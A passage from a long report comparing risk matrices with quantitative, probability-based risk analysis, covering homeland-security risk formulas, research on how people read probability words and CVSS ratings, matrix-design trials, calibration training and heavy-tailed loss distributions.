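Type B is about twice as easy as type A for each group, but type A appears four times as likely to succeed because ordinary attackers made most of the type B attempts. The defender therefore strengthens defences against type A. If this pushes attackers from A to B, their success rate roughly doubles. The example is a little strained, because elite attackers who knew B was easier must have had some other reason to choose A 1,000 times out of 1,011. Still, a vulnerability figure from past attacks reflects who attacked as well as how strong the defences were.

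Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the formula in 2010. Ezell objected that nobody had shown that methods tested on toy examples would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. Both answers are logically correct, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can misdirect money. Invented numbers can't show how often it does so in practice. Ezell's objection about scale also has some merit, because a real defender has thousands of targets and must guess what each attacker could learn.

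### What the official review found

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) assessed the department's methods at the request of the US Congress. The committee accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, and considered this breakdown a good way to organise information. It rejected multiplying the three to calculate terrorism risk, because they aren't independent and choices that affect one feed back into the others. It noted that conditional probabilities could in principle account for the dependence but not the feedback. It rated the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes as near the state of the art, but found none of the other methods yet adequate for supporting decisions.

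Scores affected money most directly through grants. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the department, awarded over $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008, and programmes covering more than half of its grant money used some form of risk analysis. The agency didn't have the staff to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1 for all of them. It weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%, and for some programmes it cut threat to 10% so that priorities would depend less on guesses about terrorists. Since population dominated the consequence figure, the committee concluded that the formula roughly amounted to counting people, and recommended that the agency admit this. It is reasonable to give less weight to a number that nobody can estimate, but population indicates what a city could lose, not how much of that loss a grant would prevent.

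Another of the department's methods did try to measure the effect of spending. Experts scored fences, gates, access control and similar features, and analysts averaged the weighted scores into a regional index. In an illustration for part of Chicago, the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements, which the department's presenters called a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee couldn't tell whether this meant a 31% fall in expected losses or something else. It also pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the "before" figure could be 63 and the "after" figure 55.

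The Department of Health and Human Services declined to rely on the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 and 2008 assessments of bioterrorism risk, partly because it received only a document and couldn't test its own options. For example, its staff wanted to group all the attacks whose victims would need respiratory care, because the same preparations would help with all of them. A list that ranks threats one by one doesn't show this overlap.

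The committee did find a case where the analysis helped an agency spend well. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used a departmental tool called TRAM, which combines many expert ratings and weights. The committee thought TRAM was too complex and its results too precise to be credible. But when the authority wanted to protect one of its sites from a bomb, the department first simulated the blast and found more damage than the authority's engineers had expected. The TRAM team then estimated how much various combinations of reinforcement and physical security would reduce the risk, and managers chose one that fit their budget. The simulation and the comparison of combinations were the useful steps.

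Replacing the formula took time. Brown and Cox complained in 2011 that the department still required grant applicants to submit risk matrices plotting threat against consequence.

### Using a ranking only to screen

Defenders of rankings can reply that a score should only pick out the risks that deserve closer study. That study would then consider costs, shared fixes and attackers before anyone decides what to spend. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts risk matrices for this kind of screening.

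The homeland security department's programme for chemical plants began with a short questionnaire, which more than 29,000 sites with dangerous chemicals filled in. A screen picked out about 6,400 of them as risky enough to regulate, and each of those had to produce a vulnerability assessment and a security plan. The National Research Council committee couldn't establish exactly how the screen defined risk, but the definition seemed to depend almost entirely on possible casualties. This helps against attackers who adapt, because they can switch to a site that the screen passed over but can't make its chemicals more dangerous. But the screen ignored economic losses, so it could miss a plant whose closure would stop an industry without killing anyone.

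A screen is safe only if nothing it discards could matter much, which depends on the bands and is easy to check. If the invented company set aside the green cells of its five-by-five matrix, it would discard the theft of its core design, which accounts for 91% of its total expected loss. On the tenfold grid with added ranks, a risk that scores 4 or less has an expected loss of at most $10,000 a year, so discarding any one of them is harmless. When a risk's probability or loss is very uncertain, the team should use the high end of the range to avoid missing something large.

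Sixty discarded risks of $8,000 a year each add up to $480,000 a year, and one cheap fix might remove them all, so someone should look through the discards for common causes. The team also has to repeat the screening after any large improvement. In the two-route example, a screen that kept only risks above 25% would discard the second route, which becomes the attacker's best option once the defender fixes the first.

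*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* rejects ranking by category even in a crisis. It recommends either a very simple calculation with real numbers for the few most important factors, or plain expert judgment, which at least doesn't hide how subjective it is. This seems too strict when the bands have fixed limits and the discarded risks are small, since a quick sort by order of magnitude is itself a very simple calculation. The advice suits grids with open-ended or purely verbal categories better, because nobody can work out the largest risk the screen might discard.

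## How people assign and read ratings

In most of the earlier examples, each risk's category matched its true probability and loss. In practice, one person chooses the category and another reads it, and researchers have tested both steps.

### What "likely" means to different readers

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, studied how people interpret the probability words used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC publishes a table defining these words, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90%. The researchers asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw no definitions,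 and another could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range printed beside each word.

The next table covers the first two groups. A reader's range fits only if all of it lies inside the official one.

| Term | Official meaning | Range fits, no definitions | Range fits, definitions available | Range entirely outside, definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 26.9% |
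| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% | 13.4% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% | 16.4% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 52.2% |

This test is strict, since someone who reads "very likely" as 85–95% fails it. Best estimates fell outside the official range less often: 53% of the time when the sentences contained only words, and 41% when numbers appeared beside the words.

Readers' errors were mostly towards 50%. Without numbers in the text, the median estimate for "very likely" was 86%, which is nearly right, but for "very unlikely" it was 33%. Printing the ranges in the text moved these medians to 90% and 17%. For risk ratings, the error at the low end matters much more. If the possible loss is $10 million, reading "very likely" as 86% instead of 90% lowers the expected loss by about 4%. Reading "very unlikely" as 33% gives an expected loss of $3.3 million, when the phrase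 was meant to imply less than $1 million.

For many readers, the words didn't work even as an ordinal scale. When the sentences contained only words, 64% of readers reversed at least one pair of terms, for example by giving "likely" a higher probability than "very likely". With numbers beside the words, 50% still did.

Half of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", and a hurried reader could have read them as meaning the opposite. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so this probably explains little of the result. The result also holds well beyond Illinois. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016) reports that the public in every sample read the statements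 as much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, most readers took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. In *Lost in translation?*, Chinese readers departed further from the official meanings than British readers did, and varied more among themselves.

Budescu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people interpreted the same probability word differently depending on how severe the event was. In a risk matrix, a risk's impact would then affect its likelihood rating, although the two axes are supposed to be separate.

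These experiments tested only readers, but raters can also differ in the words they choose. If the scale has no numbers, two people who both put a risk at 15% can describe it differently, one as "unlikely" and the other as "possible". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that organisations' official word lists differ greatly and that researchers have tested only a few. Printing the numerical range beside the word every time it appears is an easy improvement, and it works better than a separate table of definitions.

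### Clustering in the middle of the scale

Hubbard's widely repeated claim that 75% of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4 comes from his analysis of information-technology projects in *The Failure of Risk Management*, according to Talbot's *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023). The blogger eight2late presents it as a general finding, although it describes one kind of project. Neither blogger gives the number of projects or the questions asked. Talbot adds that Smith and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the airline industry in a 2009 article.

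If likelihood and impact ratings both clustered this way, and independently of each other, 56% of risks (0.75 × 0.75) would fall into four of the 25 cells in a five-by-five grid, with scores of 9, 12 or 16. In the invented company's grid, 12 is yellow and 16 is red, so a rater's choice between a 3 and a 4 would often determine the colour.

The critics attribute clustering to a bias against the ends of any scale. Talbot, whose post also advertises risk-assessment software, thinks it mostly reflects the facts, because an organisation with many likely and disastrous risks wouldn't survive long, nobody bothers to record trivial risks, and managers have usually already reduced the frequent ones. This is plausible, and the 75% figure can't refute it, because the answers alone don't show how the risks should have been rated. A fairer test would be to give two groups the same risks with different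 bands. The ratings would change with the bands if people were judging the real sizes of the risks, but would stay mostly at 3 and 4 if people were choosing those numbers out of habit.

Even if Talbot is right, the scale is poorly designed for the risks it sorts. A company whose risks nearly all fall into two categories should divide those two more finely.

### Disagreement over CVSS ratings

CVSS allows a better test of raters because it has published definitions and different people can rate the same flaw from the same description. Wunder and colleagues describe two earlier studies. In 2015, Holm and Afridi had 384 people rate flaws under CVSS version 2, and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the US national database. In 2020, Allodi and colleagues compared security experts, security students and computer science students on 30 flaws. The computer science students were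 the least accurate, but the other two groups' scores also varied widely.

Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant rated four flaws under version 3.1, and the researchers took the correct answers from similar cases in the official documentation. Two of the flaws were cross-site scripting flaws, where an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" kind, the victim has to click on a prepared link, while in the "stored" kind, the code is already on the page and runs for everyone who visits. A third flaw let an attacker intercept a connection.

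| Question | Flaw | Official answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | Google Chrome, malicious web page | Network | About 70% |
| Where must the attacker be? | Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | Local access | About 60% |
| Where must the attacker be? | Intercepted connection | Network | About 60% |
| Must a user do something? | Reflected cross-site scripting | Yes | 76% |
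| Must a user do something? | Stored cross-site scripting | Yes | 58% |
| Can the attack spread beyond the component? | Both cross-site scripting flaws | Yes | About 40% |
| Can the attack spread beyond the component? | Chrome, Acrobat and a database flaw | No | About 60% |

The results were worst for the last question, about scope. Around 40% of participants answered "yes" for every flaw, whether the official answer was yes or no, so their answers gave almost no information about individual flaws.

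Disagreements like these can change the final rating. For example, suppose anyone on the network can easily exploit a cross-site scripting flaw, and it causes a low loss of confidentiality and integrity. Under the version 3.1 formula, it scores 5.4, 6.1, 6.5 or 7.2, depending only on the answers about user action and scope. The first three scores are "medium" and the last is "high".

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, although Allodi and colleagues had found that work experience did. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but over 30% of the sample had never read it. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers conclude that the problem lies more in the definitions than in the people. Some participants also chose ratings to produce a score they already had in mind. One admitted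 choosing "physical access" arbitrarily because it gave the low score that seemed right.

The earlier finding that 68% of evaluators changed a severity rating after nine months counts everyone who changed at least one of two ratings. The 59 evaluators each re-rated two flaws, and 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed. That is still a lot for professionals looking at the same description.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement on a typical flaw, because the researchers chose questions that experts had said were contentious. Participants also worked alone, though 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores at work. Holm and Afridi's 38% may be closer to normal, since they picked most of their flaws at random. But that figure depends on treating the national database as correct, and some participants in the later survey complained that the database doesn't follow the CVSS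 guidelines strictly.

### Testing how people read a matrix

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised online trials with members of the British public. They modelled their grid on the UK National Risk Register, the government's list of major dangers. The grid's five likelihood categories run from under 0.2% to over 25%, and each boundary is about five times the one below.

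Participants answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, such as which of two risks had the larger reduction in likelihood. The category numbers make reductions harder to compare because equal steps can represent unequal changes in likelihood. A drop from category 4 to 3 takes the likelihood from 5–25% to 1–5%, while a drop from 2 to 1 takes it from 0.2–1% to under 0.2%.

In the first trial, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three grids. They answered an average of 7.21 questions correctly with the text, 7.20 with a grid of square cells, 7.60 with the standard rectangular grid, and 7.75 with a redesigned grid whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner. Only the redesigned grid did significantly better than the text, and the gain was small.

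The second trial, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the axes. Some people saw the usual 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The explanations of the categories appeared either in a separate key or directly on the axes (or in the sentences, for the text version). The average scores out of 18 were:

| Labels | Explanations | Standard grid | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
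| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. The researchers had told everyone that each level was five times the previous one, but people who saw the labels 1 to 5 still got fewer than half the questions right. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the question asking how many times likelier one risk was than another, which the new labels make easy. The new labels are also safer to multiply, because they increase in proportion to the bands.

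The growing cells made little difference. People scored between 0.2 points lower and 0.5 points higher with them than with a standard grid that had the same labels and explanations, and the difference was not significant in either trial. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet about the research by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports that people got 7 of 18 comparisons right with the ordinary matrix and 11 with the redesigned one. The redesign also includes the new labels, and the table suggests that they account for nearly all of the gain. The leaflet adds that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register adopted the new shape, which has weaker evidence behind it than the labels.

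Most participants were new to matrices. Those who already used them did comparatively well with the standard design, so professionals may gain less from the new labels. Each grid also showed only one or two risks. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the small differences they found, since a grid may have more of an advantage over text when there are twenty risks to compare.

Proto, Recchia and colleagues also used randomised trials to test colours in 2023. People tended to favour reductions that moved a risk into a different colour, even when another option was better. On the invented company's grid, suppose that two risks would each cost $200 million. Cutting the chance of one from 40% to 15% saves $50 million a year on average but leaves it red, while cutting the other from 15% to 4% saves $22 million and turns it yellow. Someone drawn to the colour change would pick the second.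 According to the leaflet, highly numerate people showed this bias most. The effect did not appear consistently across impact levels, a caveat that is missing from the leaflet but included in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a blog post that quotes the trials' conclusion. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

### Whether matrices improve decisions

None of these studies tracked the outcomes of an organisation's decisions. Sutherland and colleagues found hardly any earlier experiments on how people understand and use risk matrices, and Cox had found little rigorous research on whether the matrices help.

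Hubbard makes the strongest claim against scoring methods. In a passage quoted in an eight2late post, he calls them "borderline or worthless" and says they may lead to much worse decisions than unaided judgment. In a comment below the post, he adds that even completely ineffectual methods can have a strong placebo effect, convincing their users that they work. He was announcing research he hadn't yet published, so the comment itself isn't evidence.

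The CVSS survey offers some indirect support. Almost two thirds of participants felt confident using the system, and about three quarters or more found it useful, although their ratings of the same flaws often disagreed. But 85% also said CVSS was inconsistent, so most were aware of the problem. The survey also doesn't show that using scores made anyone more confident. Testing that would take an experiment in which some teams use a matrix and others don't, and both record how sure they are of judgments that someone can later check.

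The defenders have even less evidence. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, lists robust discussion first among the benefits, and a practitioner's experience of many workshops is some evidence for that. But he concedes in the later post that there is little research on these benefits. He also argues that many highly successful organisations use matrices, but this proves little unless failed organisations used them less, and he found no evidence either way. His better point is that critics usually study the grid alone, while a careful assessor uses threat research and historical data to fill it in and evaluates each risk afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested whether the grid adds anything to that process.

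Discussion may not require scores. One participant in the CVSS survey liked the system's questions but disliked its scoring, and a team could discuss those questions without calculating a score.

In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* (Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, 2025), healthcare professionals assessed the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a graphical method that let them mark a range on each axis. The results differed systematically, especially for probabilities. So the form people fill in affects their ratings, but the study can't show which method was more accurate because the scenarios had no known answers.

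Some simple scores have good evidence behind them. Eight2late describes work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which Hubbard himself cites, on adding up weighted factors to make clinical judgments. These sums did better than clinicians' intuition, even when the weights came from intuition, because people are good at spotting which factors matter and worse at combining them. Dawes's scores used real measurements, and researchers checked the predictions against what happened to the patients. A company could check its risk ratings the same way by keeping them and counting how many of the events it rated "likely" occurred within the year.

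## Replacing scores with probabilities

A company must decide what "likely" means as a number before it can check its ratings against events. Hubbard and Seiersen propose recording the number from the start and never converting it to a category. In the basic version, which they call a one-for-one substitution, the company keeps its existing list of risks and replaces only the ratings. In O'Reilly's *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, an online excerpt from the second edition of their book, they say that anyone with the skills to work in cybersecurity can make this substitution.

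### One risk from start to finish

The estimator replaces the likelihood category with the probability that the event happens within a year, and the impact category with a 90% interval for the loss if it does. The interval is a low and a high figure that the estimator is 90% sure the loss would fall between, with a 5% chance that it would be below the low figure and a 5% chance that it would be above the high one. For example, a security team might give a risk a 10% chance of happening within a year and a loss interval of $1 million to $10 million.

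The team also needs to know how likely each loss inside the interval is. Hubbard and Seiersen assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the bell-shaped normal curve. A lognormal loss can't be negative, and most losses are moderate while a few are very large. The middle 90% of a normal curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the two ends of the interval fix the whole distribution:

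- The mean of the logarithm is μ = (ln 1,000,000 + ln 10,000,000) / 2 = 14.97.
- Its standard deviation is σ = (ln 10,000,000 − ln 1,000,000) / 3.29 = 0.70.
- The median loss is e^μ, or $3.2 million.
- The mean loss is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about $4.0 million.

The expected loss is 10% of $4.0 million, or about $0.40 million a year. The chance of losing more than $10 million in a year is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%.

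To combine several risks, the team simulates thousands of years in a spreadsheet. For each risk in each year, a formula from Hubbard and Seiersen's book draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the event happens if the number is below the risk's probability. If the event happens, a second draw picks a loss from the lognormal distribution. The spreadsheet adds up each year's losses, and the team calculates the share of years in which the total exceeds $1 million, $2 million and so on. Plotting those shares gives a loss exceedance curve.

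The company then compares this curve with the losses it is willing to accept. Security Boulevard's *Quantitative Python* (2019) builds the second curve by asking someone in charge for a few points and joining them up. The table uses that article's points and compares them with the risk above, and with two independent risks of the same size:

| Loss in a year greater than | Chance the company accepts | One risk | Two such risks |
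|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 9.5% | 18% |
| $2 million | 60% | 7.4% | 14% |
| $3 million | 10% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| $7 million | 2% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| $9 million | 1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

One risk is within the limit at every loss level, but two together exceed it for losses of $3 million or more. The invented company's matrix would score each risk 9 and color it yellow, and the method has no way to combine them. The effect grows with the number of risks. Ten independent risks of this size together have about an 11% chance of costing more than $10 million in a year, although each alone has only a 0.5% chance.

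Readers need to check whether a curve's percentages are yearly chances or apply only if an attack occurs. In an example from ISACA's *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, if a ransomware attack occurs, there is a 20% chance that losses exceed $60 million. If the yearly chance of an attack were 10%, the yearly chance of such a loss would be 2%.

The team can use the same figures to justify a purchase. A control that cuts the chance of the event from 10% to 4% saves about $242,000 a year on average, so if it costs $150,000 a year, its return is about 62%. Ranking controls by return still has the faults of any ranked list, but the team can rerun the simulation for each combination of controls it could afford and compare the results.

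The basic model allows each event at most once a year, which doesn't suit something like phishing. Lefler's *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting* uses a Poisson distribution, which allows any number of events. Netflix's open-source tool *riskquant* also takes a frequency, where 0.1 means one loss every ten years on average. The user also enters a low and a high loss, and the tool fits a lognormal distribution to them.

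### Calibration training

A person is calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. To test this, a trainer asks them for 90% intervals on a set of trivia questions and counts how many contain the true answer. In one common exercise, the person chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer is inside their interval and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. Anyone who prefers the wheel has made the interval too narrow.

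In a conference talk, *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It*, Hubbard (2024) reports that the 90% intervals given by more than 2,000 people contained the truth 55% of the time before training and 86% afterwards. In the worked example, if the interval of $1 million to $10 million were really a 55% interval, the lognormal would be much wider, with a mean loss of $10.1 million. The expected loss would be about $1 million a year instead of $0.40 million, and the yearly chance of losing over $10 million would be 2.3% instead of 0.5%.

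These figures come from Hubbard's company, which sells consulting and training in the method. According to SC Media's *Should We Be Relying on Our Cybersecurity Risk Matrices?*, he has completed over 200 projects with it in 25 years. The talk compares scores before and after training, without an untrained comparison group. The questions were general trivia.

Independent studies find smaller effects. *Developing expert political judgment* reports on four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Training that took less than an hour improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group, as measured by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice,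 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Under 30 minutes of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence.

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement, even though one group received a score after every answer and a summary of its over- or underconfidence after each block of questions. So the evidence supports some kinds of training, but not the general claim that feedback makes people calibrated. None of these studies tested forecasts of security losses.

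Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. If 10% of a company's risks materialise each year, someone who gives each risk a 10% chance for the year is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help the company choose between risks.

Experts are inconsistent when they give probabilities, just as they are when they give ratings. Hubbard collected over 30,000 estimates from analysts, including more than 2,000 pairs in which the same person judged the same scenario twice, and attributes 21% of the variation in their answers to inconsistency. His remedy is the "lens method", which fits a statistical model to an expert's own judgments and uses the model's more consistent answers. He also combines estimates from several experts. Statements that three calibrated people each considered 70% likely were true 82% of the time, more than the 70% a plain average would give, probably because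 each person had somewhat different evidence.

### Updating on evidence

An estimate should change when new information arrives, and Hubbard and Seiersen use Bayesian methods to update it. For a yearly breach probability, they use a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a / (a + b). Each year with a breach adds 1 to a, and each year without one adds 1 to b.

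Suppose the team starts with a = 1 and b = 9. The mean is 10%, and the 90% interval for the breach probability runs from 0.6% to 28%. The team then learns that ten similar companies had one breach in total over two years. That is one company-year with a breach and 19 without, so a becomes 2 and b becomes 28. The mean falls to 6.7%, the interval narrows to between 1.2% and 15%, and the expected loss falls from $0.40 million to $0.27 million. On a matrix, the risk would have stayed in the 5–20% band.

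For frequent events, companies can now replace much of the judgment with data. In *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, Peters and Eian (2026) trained a model on 12 weeks of monitoring data from 110,924 machines in 23 organisations. Both work for Mnemonic, the security company that supplied the data. The model estimates the probability that each machine will be part of a security incident the following week. Given one machine that was part of an incident and one that wasn't, it gave the first a higher probability about 90% of the time.

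They also describe the probabilities as well calibrated, but the average gap between forecast and actual frequencies was 0.094 percentage points, which is large when incidents affected only 0.134% of machine-weeks. The total number of affected machines also varied far more than it would if machines were independent, with an overdispersion figure of 37. Simulations that treat a company's risks as independent, like the one above, can therefore badly understate the chance of a very bad year.

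### Invented numbers and false precision

A likelihood score rests on the same guess as a probability but hides it. On the invented company's grid, for example, a 3 means a chance between 5% and 20%. The usual objection to probabilities is that a figure like 10% is a guess presented as a measurement. O'Reilly's *Calibrated Estimates*, another excerpt from the book, answers that many experts who doubt they can give a probability have no trouble assigning a "medium" or a "2".

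This reply holds for categories with numerical bands, and for any category that someone multiplies, adds or uses to rank spending. It doesn't work for a category that records a fact, such as whether an attacker needs physical access to a machine. It is also weaker for purely verbal labels that only start a discussion, since a person who says "this worries me" hasn't committed to a probability. Hiding a guess is also sometimes less harmful than displaying it badly. A board may trust "$404,000" more than "yellow", even if both came from the same conversation.

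Some people object that a unique event can't have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report the counterargument that every event is unique in some way, depending on which similar events one compares it with. Their chapter is about improving forecasts of one-off geopolitical events, so such forecasts can at least be scored.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether precise probabilities add only arbitrary detail. They rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the kinds of categories that verbal expressions imply, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs an early-warning project for mass killings, that false precision can be a real concern, but that coarse categories discard information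 from the most accurate forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events.

Results from forecasting tournaments are good evidence against the claim that numbers are always falsely precise. But the forecasters answer many questions and learn the outcomes, which most security teams don't do.

A company can also check whether its uncertainty matters to the decision. Suppose the chance in the worked example could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, which puts the expected loss between $0.12 million and $1.2 million. A control that halves the risk for $50,000 a year saves at least $61,000, so it is worth buying anywhere in that range. One that costs $300,000 is worth buying only if the chance is above 15%, so the team should look for better evidence before deciding. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists reporting probabilities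 without this kind of sensitivity analysis as a common failure of risk models.

### Scarce data on rare attacks

A company that has gone ten years without a serious breach has learned little about its risk. That record has a 90% chance of occurring if the yearly probability of a breach is 1%, and a 60% chance if it is 5%. Pooling data from similar companies makes the two probabilities easy to tell apart. Among 200 such companies watched for five years, a 1% yearly probability would produce about 10 breaches and a 5% probability about 50.

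Pooling fails when there are no similar companies or when victims don't report, as when a state tries to steal a particular secret, such as one AI company's model weights. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko et al., 2026) cites a review which found that over 5,000 peer-reviewed papers on cyber risk used fewer than 100 distinct datasets.

Hubbard replies that intuition and matrices suffer from the same lack of data, so the question is which model is "less wrong". This defeats the argument that scarce data favours a matrix, but it doesn't show that the resulting probability is any good. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* reports only moderate confidence that threat modelling and probabilistic analysis usefully structure enterprise risk, partly because few models have been compared with real incidents. In some cases the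 same experts supply a model's numbers and then validate them.

Comparing two methods isn't enough either, because both could be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this point and proposes registering predictions before running experiments on how much AI helps cyber attackers. A security team can do this on a smaller scale by forecasting events frequent enough to check, such as how many staff will report a phishing email next month. If those forecasts are accurate, the team's forecasts of rare events become more credible, though not confirmed.

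### Losses larger than the lognormal allows

In the worked example, the lognormal puts the yearly chance of losing over $100 million at about 1 in 25 million. Nobody knows enough about security losses to justify that figure, which comes entirely from the shape of the curve. Researchers disagree about the shape. A guide to loss distributions by magoo lists studies that found a power law, a lognormal and a gamma distribution.

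Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size grows tenfold. Henderson and colleagues tested this on insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations, and measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims from each year. A power law was plausible, with each tenfold increase in size making an incident about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal fitted slightly better, but not by enough to rule out either one.

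If losses in the worked example followed the lognormal up to $10 million and became 5.5 times rarer with each tenfold increase after that, the chance of losing over $100 million would be about 1 in 1,100 a year instead of 1 in 25 million. The expected loss would be infinite unless something limited the size of a loss, because the rare losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. With a limit of $1 billion, the expected loss would be about $0.83 million a year, and with a limit of $10 billion, about $1.35 million, compared with $0.40 million under the lognormal.

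This is a stress test, not an estimate, because Henderson and colleagues' rate describes incidents across many companies rather than one company's losses. But it shows that the expected loss, which this method treats as reliable, can depend mainly on an assumption about losses nobody has observed.

Their own forecasts are very uncertain too. They expect an incident 100 times the size of the largest in their data, which they put at $200 billion, about once every 206 years. The standard deviation of that interval across repeated samples of the data is 621 years.

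The interval can be wrong as well as the distribution. jabenninghoff's *rq prototype* uses a lognormal distribution from a 2022 industry report on breach losses, with μ = 12.56 and σ = 3.07. Its 90% interval runs from about $1,800 to $44 million, and its mean of $32 million is over 100 times its median. The distribution covers organisations of every size, so a single company's range should be narrower, but $1 million to $10 million still looks rather narrow by comparison. A careful team would rerun the simulation with a wider interval and a heavier tail to see whether its decisions change.

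### Cost and uptake

The basic method requires few resources. O'Reilly's *The Rapid Risk Audit*, also from the book, says a first model shouldn't be much more complicated than a risk matrix and needs only a spreadsheet. *How To Do Rapid Risk Interviews* (Seiersen, 2025) describes an even simpler version for a new head of security with no staff or budget. Each interview takes at most a couple of hours, and the summary takes a week.

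In Seiersen's example, a client thinks a ransomware gang could steal between 5 million and 50 million records, with a median of 35 million. At $0.58 a record, the low, median and high losses are $2.9 million, $20.3 million and $29 million. Weighting them 30%, 40% and 30% gives a mean of $17.7 million. Seiersen multiplies this by a 2.5% yearly chance of the theft, for an expected annual loss of $443,000.

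He uses the same 2.5% for every kind of event, from fraud to cloud outages, and calls it a naive forecast. The ranking therefore depends only on the size of the losses, so this version gives less information about likelihood than a five-category scale does. A full analysis would estimate each probability separately and cost more. The example also shows a risk of fitting lognormals by default. A lognormal fitted to the client's low and high figures would have a median of $9.2 million, less than half what the client said.

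Seiersen reports that one such interview revealed in a couple of days that a company held many terabytes of poorly protected personal data. He says the company doubled its insurance limits as a result. He had an interest in that outcome, because he was chief risk officer of Resilience, a cyber insurance company, when he wrote the guide. The interview also contributed more to the discovery of the data than the arithmetic did.

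Getting managers to use the results may be harder than producing them. *Annie Oakleying the Risk Cube* (Braxton, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a lasting divide between managers who think in grids of specific risks and analysts who think in curves. The analysts have better mathematics but struggle to present their results in a form managers recognise. Hubbard says decision makers understand the results "just fine if explained well", but his experience comes from consulting for clients who chose to hire him.

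Adoption seems to be growing. Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *Enterprise Cyber Risk Quantification*, cites a survey in which 58% of organisations were using or planning to use FAIR, up from 46% a year earlier. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a framework that, like Hubbard and Seiersen's method, estimates how often losses occur and how large they are. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the framework, ran the survey, and a software vendor published the article. The figures also include organisations that planned to use FAIR but may never start.

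Talbot defends matrices by arguing that a risk on the "high" list needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth, and that no tool can reliably order more than a small fraction of random pairs of risks. Two loss estimates with wide, overlapping ranges can leave the order in doubt, but the simulation also shows how much doubt there is. Someone deciding between a $50,000 control and a $300,000 one needs to know the size of the risk as well as its rank.

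## How security levels for model weights are built

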